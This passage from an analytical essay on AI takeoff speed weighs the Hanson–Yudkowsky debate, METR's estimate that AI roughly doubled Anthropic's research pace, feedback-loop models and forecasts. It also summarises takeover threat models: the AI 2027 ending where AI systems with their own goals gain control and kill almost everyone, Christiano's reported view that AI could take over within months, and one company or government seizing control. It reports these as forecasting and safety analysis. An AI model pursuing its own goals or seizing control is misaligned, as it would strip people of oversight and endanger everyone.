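The post concludes that Hanson did a little better, although someone who cared a lot about Cyc could call it a draw. Yudkowsky did worst on the question of computing power. He had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as intelligent as a human. Hanson expected successes to come when cheaper hardware let people apply old methods on a larger scale, which fairly describes much of what followed. Later work on scaling has strengthened his case, because even the most important new algorithm of the period needed enormous computing power to show its full value.

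Yudkowsky says that he came out of the debate better than Hanson, and again cites the breadth of GPT-3. The post agrees that simple networks turned out to be surprisingly general, but its author searched the debate and could not find Yudkowsky clearly predicting this.

The post's verdict on small insights is its weakest. It relies partly on a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through a hundred little things. A commenter objected that the main difference was far more computing power, and that the transformer's central idea was very simple. GPT-4 was an unusually big step. It scored about 13 points higher on Epoch's index than the version of GPT-3.5 from three months later, and The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that no later model has led for nearly as long. If Altman is right, a large step between products can come from many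 improvements released together, without any large insight.

The post also appeared two years before Gundlach and colleagues published their results. Yudkowsky had guessed that about ten insights separated the AI of the time from human level, and perhaps only one or two important ones. If a single design change supplied 72 per cent of the measured doublings, he deserves more credit on this question than the post gives him. But Hanson expected a few large insights and many small ones, and the transformer plus hundreds of minor improvements fits that well.

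None of these predictions tests the claim that mattered most to Yudkowsky, that an AI improving itself could leave everyone else behind within weeks or even hours. AI had not taken over its own research when the post appeared, so Hanson's better record up to then is only indirect evidence about what would happen once it did.

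## What has happened as AI systems take over AI research?

By 2026, AI systems were doing much of the work of building their successors. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The rate had been flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of suggesting it for an engineer to copy and paste, and rose faster in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer.

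Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. Its measurements from September 2026 are more informative about research. Claude was writing over 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic approved, and the share of research and development work done with only high-level supervision had risen from 1 per cent in March to 26 per cent in August.

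If that trend continues, AI will soon be leading the research instead of people. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. As recently as February 2026, a simple model by the METR researcher Thomas Kwa put 99 per cent automation at around 2032 (METR, *Notes*). Todd's dates depend on a few months of very fast change, and the last tasks may be much harder to automate than the first.

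### How much more do researchers get done?

The share of research work that AI does is a poor guide to how much faster the research goes. Uplift, the factor by which AI assistance multiplies researchers' output, is a better guide but much harder to measure.

Kwa (2026) argues that if the new code in Anthropic's eightfold rise is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models all imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. To see roughly why, suppose coding has a weight of one third in research and the elasticity of substitution between coding and everything else is 1. Eight times the code then multiplies research output by the cube root of 8, which is 2. If the weight is one half, output rises by a factor of about 2.8.

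Others at METR disagree with Kwa, and he makes a big assumption about quality. In a test METR described in March 2026, software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard benchmark's checks.

Other estimates from the first half of the year varied widely. *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.4 times at the start of 2026, rising to 1.6 times by the spring. Anthropic then reported a fourfold uplift among its own staff from Mythos, its new and larger model. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI systems or to lose them and have every technical employee work four times as fast, in meetings and thinking as well as in coding. Redwood considered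 an uplift that large very unlikely.

There are good reasons to distrust surveys of this kind. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied on one, and found that it provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers from people about their productivity. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research might accelerate greatly before AI could do all of it. Six months later, METR concluded that such an acceleration was probably happening.

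### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of the loop so far. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

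The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the growth in scores since October 2025 with the growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

| What METR estimated | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95 per cent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
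| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The main estimate is that Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two. But the choice of method affects the result at least as much as noise in the data does, since one defensible analysis shows hardly any acceleration. The estimate is lower when METR includes other developers. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, but it would not be surprised if the true speedup were a factor near 1.3 or 3.

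The result also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier estimate was about 1.7 times, and that adding recent internal models raised it to 1.9 times. With only the public models, it would be easier to argue that Mythos caused a single jump and that the pace otherwise stayed the same.

METR guesses that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent, although other factors probably helped to start it in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Even so, Bot Mutiny reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" there. The acceleration so far therefore comes from people working with AI that is still some way short of community level.

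Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up over the next year. This counts against the expectation that a shortage of chips for experiments would already be holding researchers back. It is weaker evidence about full automation, because far more automated researchers would then be competing for the same chips.

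Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other AI developers. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, other intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Public evidence supports the claim that scores are rising faster, but the claims about the cause and the absence of bottlenecks rest mainly on METR's judgement.

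*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

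Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) reports that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided that automation is a plausible cause. In its stock-market listing documents, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that those models had already passed their early-warning threshold.

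The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Greenblatt, who had doubted that a new paradigm would cause a sudden jump, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra argues that if AI is doubling progress, it must be doing much more than a second human research community would, because labour is only one of the inputs to progress.

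Cotra first separates the growth in effective compute that comes from better methods from the growth that comes from larger training runs. If each originally supplied half, and total growth doubles while training runs grow no faster than before, better methods have to supply three times as much growth as before. If they originally supplied two thirds, the factor is 2.5. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, which also allows for doubt about how much of the acceleration is due to AI.

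In her second step, she treats researchers' labour and computing power for experiments as separate inputs. She assumes that they matter equally and that the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, so research effort is proportional to the square root of their product. If computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, tripling research effort takes nine times as much labour, and doubling it takes four times as much.

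The third step accounts for research getting harder. Suppose that, at the old pace of progress, the labour needed doubled each year, and hiring supplied the increase. At twice that pace, the labour needed quadruples each year. Hiring still supplies only one doubling, so the uplift from AI must also double each year. An uplift of 6 at the start would have to reach about 8.5 after six months and 12 after a year to maintain the new pace. Because several months of acceleration have already passed, Cotra estimates the present uplift at roughly 10, but calls this very uncertain.

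She means as much of a speedup as if every researcher at Anthropic had ten days for each day that passed outside, which is stronger than a tenfold increase in staff. She doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped up Anthropic's research this much.

The answer depends heavily on the starting estimate. The table applies her first two steps to METR's various figures, assuming that AI caused 80 per cent of the acceleration and that better methods originally supplied half of the progress.

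| Overall pace | Pace of algorithmic progress due to AI | Labour uplift needed at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times (lowest analysis) | 1.16 times | 1.3 times |
| 1.4 times (all developers) | 1.64 times | 2.7 times |
| 1.9 times (main estimate) | 2.44 times | 6 times |
| 2.9 times (highest analysis) | 4.04 times | 16 times |

The required uplift also depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power. At an elasticity of 2, the uplift required for the main estimate is about 4.5 instead of 6. At 0.5, no uplift would be enough, because labour alone could at most double the effort. If METR is right about both the size and the cause of the acceleration, labour and computing power can't be such poor substitutes, at least at the present scale.

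Cotra points out that Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from internal models, close to her own figure. But METR put little trust in the company's earlier survey, so these reports are weaker support for her figure than they seem. The figures on supervision do not explain a tenfold uplift either. If AI did 26 per cent of the work with no human effort, and people did the rest as slowly as before, researchers would get only about 1.35 times as much done. Nearly all of the uplift would have to come from AI making people much faster at work they still direct closely. That is possible, since Claude now writes most of the code, but a tenfold uplift requires AI to save nine tenths of the time the same work used to take, including the time spent choosing experiments and interpreting them.

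Her more alarming claim is that the acceleration could compound. Better AI should speed researchers up further, and they should then improve AI sooner. She says a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

Whether that happens depends on whether uplift grows faster than research gets harder. In the example above, uplift had to double every year to keep the pace constant, so the pace would rise only if uplift grew faster than that. An increase from about 1.6 in the spring to 10 in the autumn would be far faster. But the first number is an outside estimate for engineering work and the second is an inference about all research labour, so comparing them is weak evidence of how fast uplift is growing. Measurements made the same way every few months would be more useful than either number.

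### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam made the opposite case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), six weeks before METR published. He expects AI to improve incredibly quickly compared with almost any other technology, but estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He argues that keeping up the current pace requires exponentially growing resources and may also require better AI. In his view, AI's growing role in research could therefore be keeping progress on its old trend as ideas get harder to find.

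Naam's estimate is easier to compare with METR's if both are expressed in terms of k, which comes from Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor. Each gain in software makes AI more useful to researchers, which leads to a further gain k times as large. If the numbers of people and chips keep growing at their old rates, the growth law implies that the pace of algorithmic progress settles at 1/(1 − k) times its old level.

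If Naam's "five to ten times" refers to the threshold of k = 1, where the loop sustains itself, then k is now between 0.1 and 0.2, and AI would eventually make algorithmic progress only 11 to 25 per cent faster. METR's lowest estimate of k, about 0.14, falls within that range. Its main estimate is about 0.59, which means the loop would need to be only 1.7 times stronger to reach the threshold. With all developers included, k is about 0.39, and the loop would need to be about 2.6 times stronger.

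These values are right only if the pace has already settled, and a year is probably too short for that. If AI tools gave researchers a large one-time boost, the pace is temporarily high and k is lower than calculated. If the pace is still rising, k is higher and could already exceed 1. Still, the calculation shows that progress can double in speed, and stay doubled, while k remains well below the threshold of 1.

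METR's assessment is therefore strong evidence against Naam's claim that there were no signs of acceleration, but much weaker evidence against his main conclusion. He had allowed for this kind of surprise, noting that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

In a July 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues model whether feedback could become strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. They also caution that one year of faster benchmark gains could be the first half of what they call a "growth spurt", before progress stalls on the hard parts.

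In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson divides the feedback loop into three links. A higher score on the capabilities index brings more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort raises the score. He thinks the first link is much stronger than he used to believe, because a moderate rise in scores seems to have brought a big increase in useful labour.

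He changed his mind less about the second link. Progress has roughly doubled in speed without computing power accelerating to match, which rules out the strictest views on bottlenecks, including some he has seen economists defend. But he always thought a shortage of computing power was more likely to become serious later. Some new algorithms may also show their value only in larger training runs, as the transformer did. Progress could then slow sharply if the stock of chips stopped growing.

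On the third link, Davidson argues that even sceptics who accept that progress has become faster must accept that at least one of the links is stronger than expected. Someone who doubts that AI provided the extra labour has to conclude that each unit of effort achieved more, for example because reinforcement learning opened up easy gains. That would raise the estimated returns to research.

Davidson now expects full automation of AI research much sooner, but he has moved only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion afterwards, and says it "could go either way". This seems the right reading of the evidence, because METR measured how much AI helps while people still do an essential part of the work and the supply of chips keeps growing, whereas a software intelligence explosion would have to continue without human work or a growing supply of chips.

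### A steeper line or a rising curve?

The most awkward challenge to the idea that AI caused the acceleration is its timing. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist breaks the capabilities index down by company and finds that the doubling of the industry's pace in 2024 was mostly an acceleration at OpenAI, around the time it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models show no similar acceleration that year. Anthropic's pace doubled in late 2025, and its progress looks roughly linear before and after that.

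Each company has therefore sped up once. If reasoning models explain OpenAI's acceleration, the same change could have reached Anthropic a year later. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's acceleration, because they were not good enough at the time. If coding agents had doubled the pace at Anthropic, one might expect a second doubling at OpenAI, which also uses them heavily. According to nostalgebraist, there is no second doubling in the public scores, and the frontier is not moving four times as fast as before 2024.

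Part of the reply is that the comparison omits other companies' unreleased models. But adding internal models only raised Anthropic's estimate from 1.7 to 1.9, so including other companies' models probably wouldn't reveal a full second doubling. METR saw evidence about the cause that nostalgebraist did not, and it had already allowed for non-AI factors in late 2025. It is quite possible that reinforcement learning started Anthropic's acceleration and that AI assistance has since kept it going, as METR seems to believe. Without the redacted evidence, outsiders can't reliably tell how much each contributed.

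Another commenter, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's graph with different trend lines in *dprkay's Shortform*. dprkay found that the data also fit a jump when Mythos appeared, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, but do not fit a jump with no change in slope. On this reading, the lasting acceleration is smaller than METR's 1.9, and part of the year's gain came from a single move to a larger family of models.

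None of these descriptions shows a pace that keeps rising. Two straight lines, the second steeper than the first, show a one-off increase. But a year of data could easily hide continuing acceleration. METR's new trend is about 29 points a year on Anthropic's index. A 29-point rise could come from a steady pace, or from one that grew from 21 points a year at the start to 37 at the end. Halfway through the year, those two paths are only 2 points apart, slightly more than the 1.6 or 1.7 points that, by dprkay's estimate, separate two versions of what seems to be the same model.

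If the two paths continued, they would be 6 points apart after another six months and 16 after a year, so the difference would be visible fairly soon. The data so far show that the pace has risen, but not whether it is still rising.

Benchmarks may no longer measure AI capabilities well by then. Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that the best models already answer nearly everything correctly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude from METR's tests of public models that the models' research abilities are getting harder to measure as they improve.

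Counting discoveries would avoid some of these problems. In August 2026, METR published a note by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush that uses public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to look for signs that language models have sped up discovery. An earlier note separates human from AI contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. These records measure results instead of test scores, and anyone can check them. But the number of discoveries also rises when more people join the search or spend more on computing, and the records leave out whatever companies keep secret, which is probably the most important part of AI research.

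There is even less evidence on whether one insight or many improvements produced the acceleration. If nostalgebraist is right, a single approach, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, gave two companies a steeper trend at different times. That would match earlier reasoning models, where one new method led to a long series of smaller gains. The jump at Mythos seems to be more an effect of size, since Mythos belonged to a family of larger models than its predecessors.

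AI's contribution to the acceleration is more likely to consist of many small improvements. Coding agents help with almost every experiment a researcher runs, and METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions alone where they would matter most. A list of Anthropic's recent algorithmic gains and their sizes would show whether a few account for most of the total. METR saw estimates of the company's algorithmic progress, but Anthropic redacted them.

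## How do the two disputes together decide the speed of takeoff?

The size of each improvement does not determine whether improvements come faster and faster. Anthropic's pace could have doubled because of one new training method or hundreds of small fixes, and in either case the next doubling could take more or less time than the last. Each question has two possible answers, so together they give four kinds of takeoff.

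| | Returns accelerate | Returns fade |
|---|---|---|
| Many small steps | Fast but continuous takeoff | Gradual takeoff |
| A large step | Sudden jump, then an explosion | Sudden jump, then slow progress |

### Four takeoffs from one starting point

Suppose community-level AI arrives on 1 January 2028 and, without a large step, would take six months to double software efficiency. The numbers below come from the growth law, using the earlier values of λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4 for accelerating returns or 0.8 for fading returns. In the two cases with a large step, a new method also multiplies efficiency by 100 on the first day. Efficiency is 1 just before the AI arrives.

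| | July 2028 | January 2029 | January 2030 | January 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small steps, accelerating | 2 | 4.5 | 38 | 1,800 |
| Small steps, fading | 2 | 3.7 | 10 | 24 |
| Large step, accelerating | 710 | 19,000 | formula breaks down | formula breaks down |
| Large step, fading | 130 | 175 | 290 | 460 |

In the fast but continuous takeoff, 2028 looks fairly ordinary. New models come out a little more often, and each is somewhat better than the last. By January 2030 efficiency is doubling every three months, and a year later every six weeks. No single release is a shock, but someone who stopped following AI in 2029 would hardly recognise it in 2031. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known scenario of this kind. Christiano also expects progress to come in small steps and to become very fast once AI does the research.

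The gradual takeoff looks the same for the first six months. Then each doubling takes longer, nearly ten months by January 2030 and more than eleven by January 2031. Companies keep releasing better models, but the AI researchers only partly make up for the growing difficulty of the work. Naam and Lambert defend a view close to this one.

If a large step comes first and returns accelerate, one company's AI workforce grows a hundredfold in January 2028. The larger workforce doubles efficiency again in about ten weeks instead of six months. By January 2029 efficiency has risen 19,000-fold, and in July the formula breaks down because it gives an infinite value. This is Yudkowsky's scenario, though he would expect it to happen faster.

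With fading returns, the same shock in January 2028 leads to years of disappointing progress. The next doubling takes 15 months because the jump has used up the easiest improvements to find. Few people forecast this, but it resembles what Gundlach and colleagues found in the history of language models, where long periods of refinement separated rare changes of design. This scenario assumes that the new method brings no easy improvements of its own. Reasoning models did bring some, and progress sped up after they appeared.

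A step this large matters more than accelerating returns for a long time. The case with a large step and fading returns stays ahead of the continuous explosion until September 2030. If the step is large enough to reach superintelligence almost by itself, as in Byrnes's scenario, whether returns then accelerate or fade hardly matters.

The dates are only illustrative. If the first doubling took one month, as Eth and Davidson think it might, the three years would shrink to six months. One insight could also settle both questions, since making AI much better at AI theory might both cause a jump and turn fading returns into accelerating ones.

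### Why a slow takeoff changes the world sooner

Christiano measures takeoff by world output instead of software. He calls a takeoff slow if output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. AI Impacts gives the longer version of his definition, in which an eight-year doubling also comes before a two-year doubling, and so on. Under this version, economic growth in a slow takeoff would rise through about 9, 19 and 41 per cent a year before it reached 100 per cent. Christiano chose the threshold so that a fast takeoff would be faster than any precedent in economic history.

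The word "slow" is misleading, because in a slow takeoff AI has a large effect earlier. Suppose two worlds in which output first doubles within a single year in 2040. In the slow world, output has already doubled between 2035 and 2039. In the fast world, it has grown by 3 per cent a year over the same period, or about 13 per cent in total. The slow world starts 2040 with nearly 1.8 times the fast world's output because weaker AI systems have been working in its economy for years. If those systems also help with AI research, the most powerful AI should arrive sooner too.

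This difference matters to Christiano because it changes the state of the world when dangerous AI arrives. In a slow takeoff, governments and companies have already gone through several years of upheaval. In a fast one, the world might look much as it did before, except that somebody is about to gain an overwhelming advantage.

World output is a late indicator, however. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues that people could lose the ability to change the outcome before growth speeds up. Davidson expected AI to go from being able to do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to all of them in about three years, but thought companies would take about ten years to put it to work, if it was safe to use.

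A takeoff can also be continuous and still fail Christiano's test. If AI goes from automating research to superintelligence in two years, output may not have time to double over four years first, even if every step is small. His definition is a good measure of how much the economy will have changed beforehand, but not of whether progress jumped.

### What forecasters expect

Most numerical forecasts assume that abilities rise continuously with effective compute, so they mainly disagree about returns.

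Davidson's 2023 model is an early example. He estimated that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20 per cent of them. Effective compute in the largest training runs would probably grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff, and could grow 100-fold. Closing the gap would take nearly six years at fivefold growth and two years at 100-fold growth. Davidson gave about a 15 per cent chance that closing it would take less than a year, even with no discontinuity.

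Davidson's odds depended heavily on how much computation human-level AI would need. When he assumed 100,000 times less than his best guess, the overall chance of a takeoff within a year rose from 25 to 40 per cent. Davidson's model originally predicted human-level AI in 2040. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that the same model, with newer data, predicts the late 2020s or early 2030s, because chips and algorithms improved faster than he expected.

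*AI 2027* presents a scenario rather than odds. By early 2026, an American company called OpenBrain is using AI to make algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast. A year later, its AI can do nearly all of its coding, and China steals the model. Over the rest of 2027, AI takes over the research and reaches superintelligence. In one ending, OpenBrain keeps racing, AI systems with their own goals gain control, and by 2030 they have killed almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design that turns out to work.

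Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 was their most likely year for human-level AI, not their median. Their forecasts have since moved in both directions. The December 2025 model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous version.

The team's new model also moved their median case from accelerating to fading returns. In the older model, each doubling of the speed-up from AI took about 70 per cent as long as the one before. The new model focuses on research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. With Eli Lifland's median settings, each doubling took 20 per cent longer than the last if only taste improved. Doublings got shorter in 38 per cent of the simulations. New chips and better coding could still lead to superintelligence even in the median case.

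In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress was running at about 65 per cent of the AI 2027 scenario's pace, which they later raised to 75 per cent (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*). At 65 per cent, the takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. Kokotajlo then moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their dates slightly earlier again, but they also accounted for the time needed to train each new model, which made very fast takeoffs less likely (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

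Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, expects a slower takeoff than the scenario describes. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gives separate odds for AI that is smarter than the best humans and for AI that could advance technology by a century in one year. The table compares his odds with Davidson's and with those Lifland gave in December 2025 and in an August 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *50*.

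| Forecaster | Start | End | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | AI could do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks | AI could do all of them | 25 per cent under 1 year, 50 per cent under 3, 60 per cent under 5 |
| Lifland, AI Futures Project, 2025 | AI replaces all of a company's coders | Superintelligence | 30 per cent under 1 year, 60 per cent under 3 |
| Lifland, AXRP, 2026 | Same | Same | 50 per cent under 2 years, 80 per cent under 10 |
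| Alexander, Astral Codex Ten, 2026 | AI could do 90 per cent of knowledge jobs | AI clearly smarter than top geniuses in 90 per cent of fields | 25 per cent under 1 year, 50 per cent under 4, 75 per cent under 10 |
| Alexander, Astral Codex Ten, 2026 | Same | AI that could advance technology by a century in one year | 25 per cent under 2 years, 50 per cent under 10, 75 per cent under 50 |

The forecasts start and end at different points, so the rows are not directly comparable. But each forecast gives a substantial chance both to a takeoff of a year or two and to a much longer one.

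Alexander's last row is much slower because he thinks invention requires tinkering, meaning that many people have to use and adapt one level of technology before anyone has the insights needed for the next. If each level takes more than a year to spread, no amount of intelligence can produce a hundred levels in one year. He also offers the counterargument that people discovered more technology between 2025 and 2026 than in the century before 4000 BC, so the pace of invention can clearly rise by a huge factor.

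His argument is strongest for machines and medicines, which people have to build and try out. It is weaker for AI research, because a company can install a new training method everywhere at once and have thousands of AI agents tinker with it. AI might therefore become superhuman quickly while physical technology advanced more slowly. Alexander expects something like this. His median estimate is that human-level AI will take ten years to spread to half of the knowledge jobs it could do, so he thinks superhuman AI will probably exist before human-level AI has finished spreading.

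### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's report from inside Anthropic led forecasters to bring many of these dates forward. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 10 November 2026). They define this as AI good enough that a company would rather keep it and lose all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will match or beat top human experts at virtually every cognitive task by the end of 2027. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development substantially.

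They calculate that AI is already making progress 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of that by November. They then kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's figure, and the median date for the superhuman researcher among these was February 2027. The median was later when they also required a smaller speed-up in May. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The filtering is reasonable if AI caused the acceleration, but it selects the wrong futures if much of the acceleration had another cause.

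The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to equal the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027, but earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less than 50 per cent likely and that some people are overreacting.

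Mowshowitz also reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon, thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and has called for a pause. If Christiano is right about the timing, the takeoff would probably count as fast under his own definition, because world output is not yet doubling every four years.

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research, not what happens after it. A superhuman AI researcher might still need data from other fields before it could match experts in them, and METR did not study how long that would take.

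He also doubts that AI caused most of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation, but not in the computing power used for experiments. According to a published model, if that computing power grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. In an OpenAI survey, the median researcher would have given up 30 per cent of the team's computing power, or 40 per cent of its staff, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this amounts to working about 1.3 times as fast, far below the 12 times that Anthropic's staff informally reported. The 1.3 figure is too low for AI's total effect, because the survey compared the latest AI with an older model rather than with no AI, but it is still a good reason to be cautious about the figure of 12.

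### How much warning there would be

If AI improves in small steps, the public sees weaker versions of a dangerous ability before the full one arrives. If returns diminish, people could then have many years to respond. If returns accelerate, progress is slow at first and very fast later, so a government that waits for clear evidence might use up most of the time it had to act.

Watching trends is therefore useful in both of these cases, and more useful if companies report their data quickly. It helps much less before a large step, because trends mostly describe existing methods.

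A small disaster might also serve as a warning. Alexander gives a 50 per cent chance that, before it is too late to stop AI, one will frighten people as much as the 11 September attacks or the start of the Covid pandemic did. For that to happen, someone must have put an AI in charge of something important, and the AI must be capable enough to cause serious harm but not careful enough to wait. In a fast takeoff, AI could become superintelligent inside a laboratory before such a disaster happens.

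A clear warning helps only if people can act on it. In *AI 2027*, the company is a few months ahead, so it can't pause for longer without falling behind. In the AXRP interview, Lifland says the team tried to write a good ending in which making AI safe took much longer, but couldn't find one with realistic politics.

### How far one project could get ahead

Accelerating returns make a small lead more valuable. Suppose two companies are on the same path, three months apart. In the fast but continuous case, the leader's software is 1.5 times as good as its rival's in January 2029 and 3.6 times as good two years later. In the gradual case, the leader's advantage shrinks from about 1.3 times to 1.2 times over the same period. A jump could immediately give one company a hundredfold advantage that would last until its rivals found or stole the method.

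Theft could close such a gap quickly. Lifland and colleagues forecast in November that China would probably be able to steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself. There is also some evidence against a runaway lead so far. Tadepalli points out that Google DeepMind's public models had largely caught up with Anthropic's and OpenAI's by November, after being far behind six months earlier. The gap between unreleased models may be larger.

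Lifland thinks that during a fast takeoff there could be a moment when one company or government could take control of the future. Many different AI systems might exist later, but what they did would depend on a choice made at that moment. Alexander finds it hard to imagine a company taking control secretly, because its chief executive would need help from the people who train the AI and those who guard it. He worries more about a government doing so. A slower takeoff would give employees, courts and voters more time to notice an attempt by either.

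### Whether the first dangerous system resembles earlier ones

Developers learn how to make AI safe mostly by studying the systems they have. If progress comes in small steps, the first dangerous system will be a modified version of one they have already tested, and its faults will probably be familiar. If that system comes from a new paradigm, safety methods developed for language models might not work on it at all.

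Fast continuous progress is in between. Each model resembles the previous one, but several generations may pass while researchers are still studying the first. In the example, software improves nearly fiftyfold during 2030, so a safety test from January could be badly out of date by December.

People who prefer a slow, continuous takeoff therefore disagree about whether to delay AI now. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that such a takeoff is more likely if human-level AI arrives soon, and that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it. In the AI Futures Model, by contrast, doublings shortened at least as quickly as in the older *AI 2027* model in 35 per cent of the simulations where AI became a superhuman coder in 2027, compared with 17 per cent of all simulations. Kokotajlo isn't sure that his model is right about this, because a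 later takeoff would begin with far more chips.
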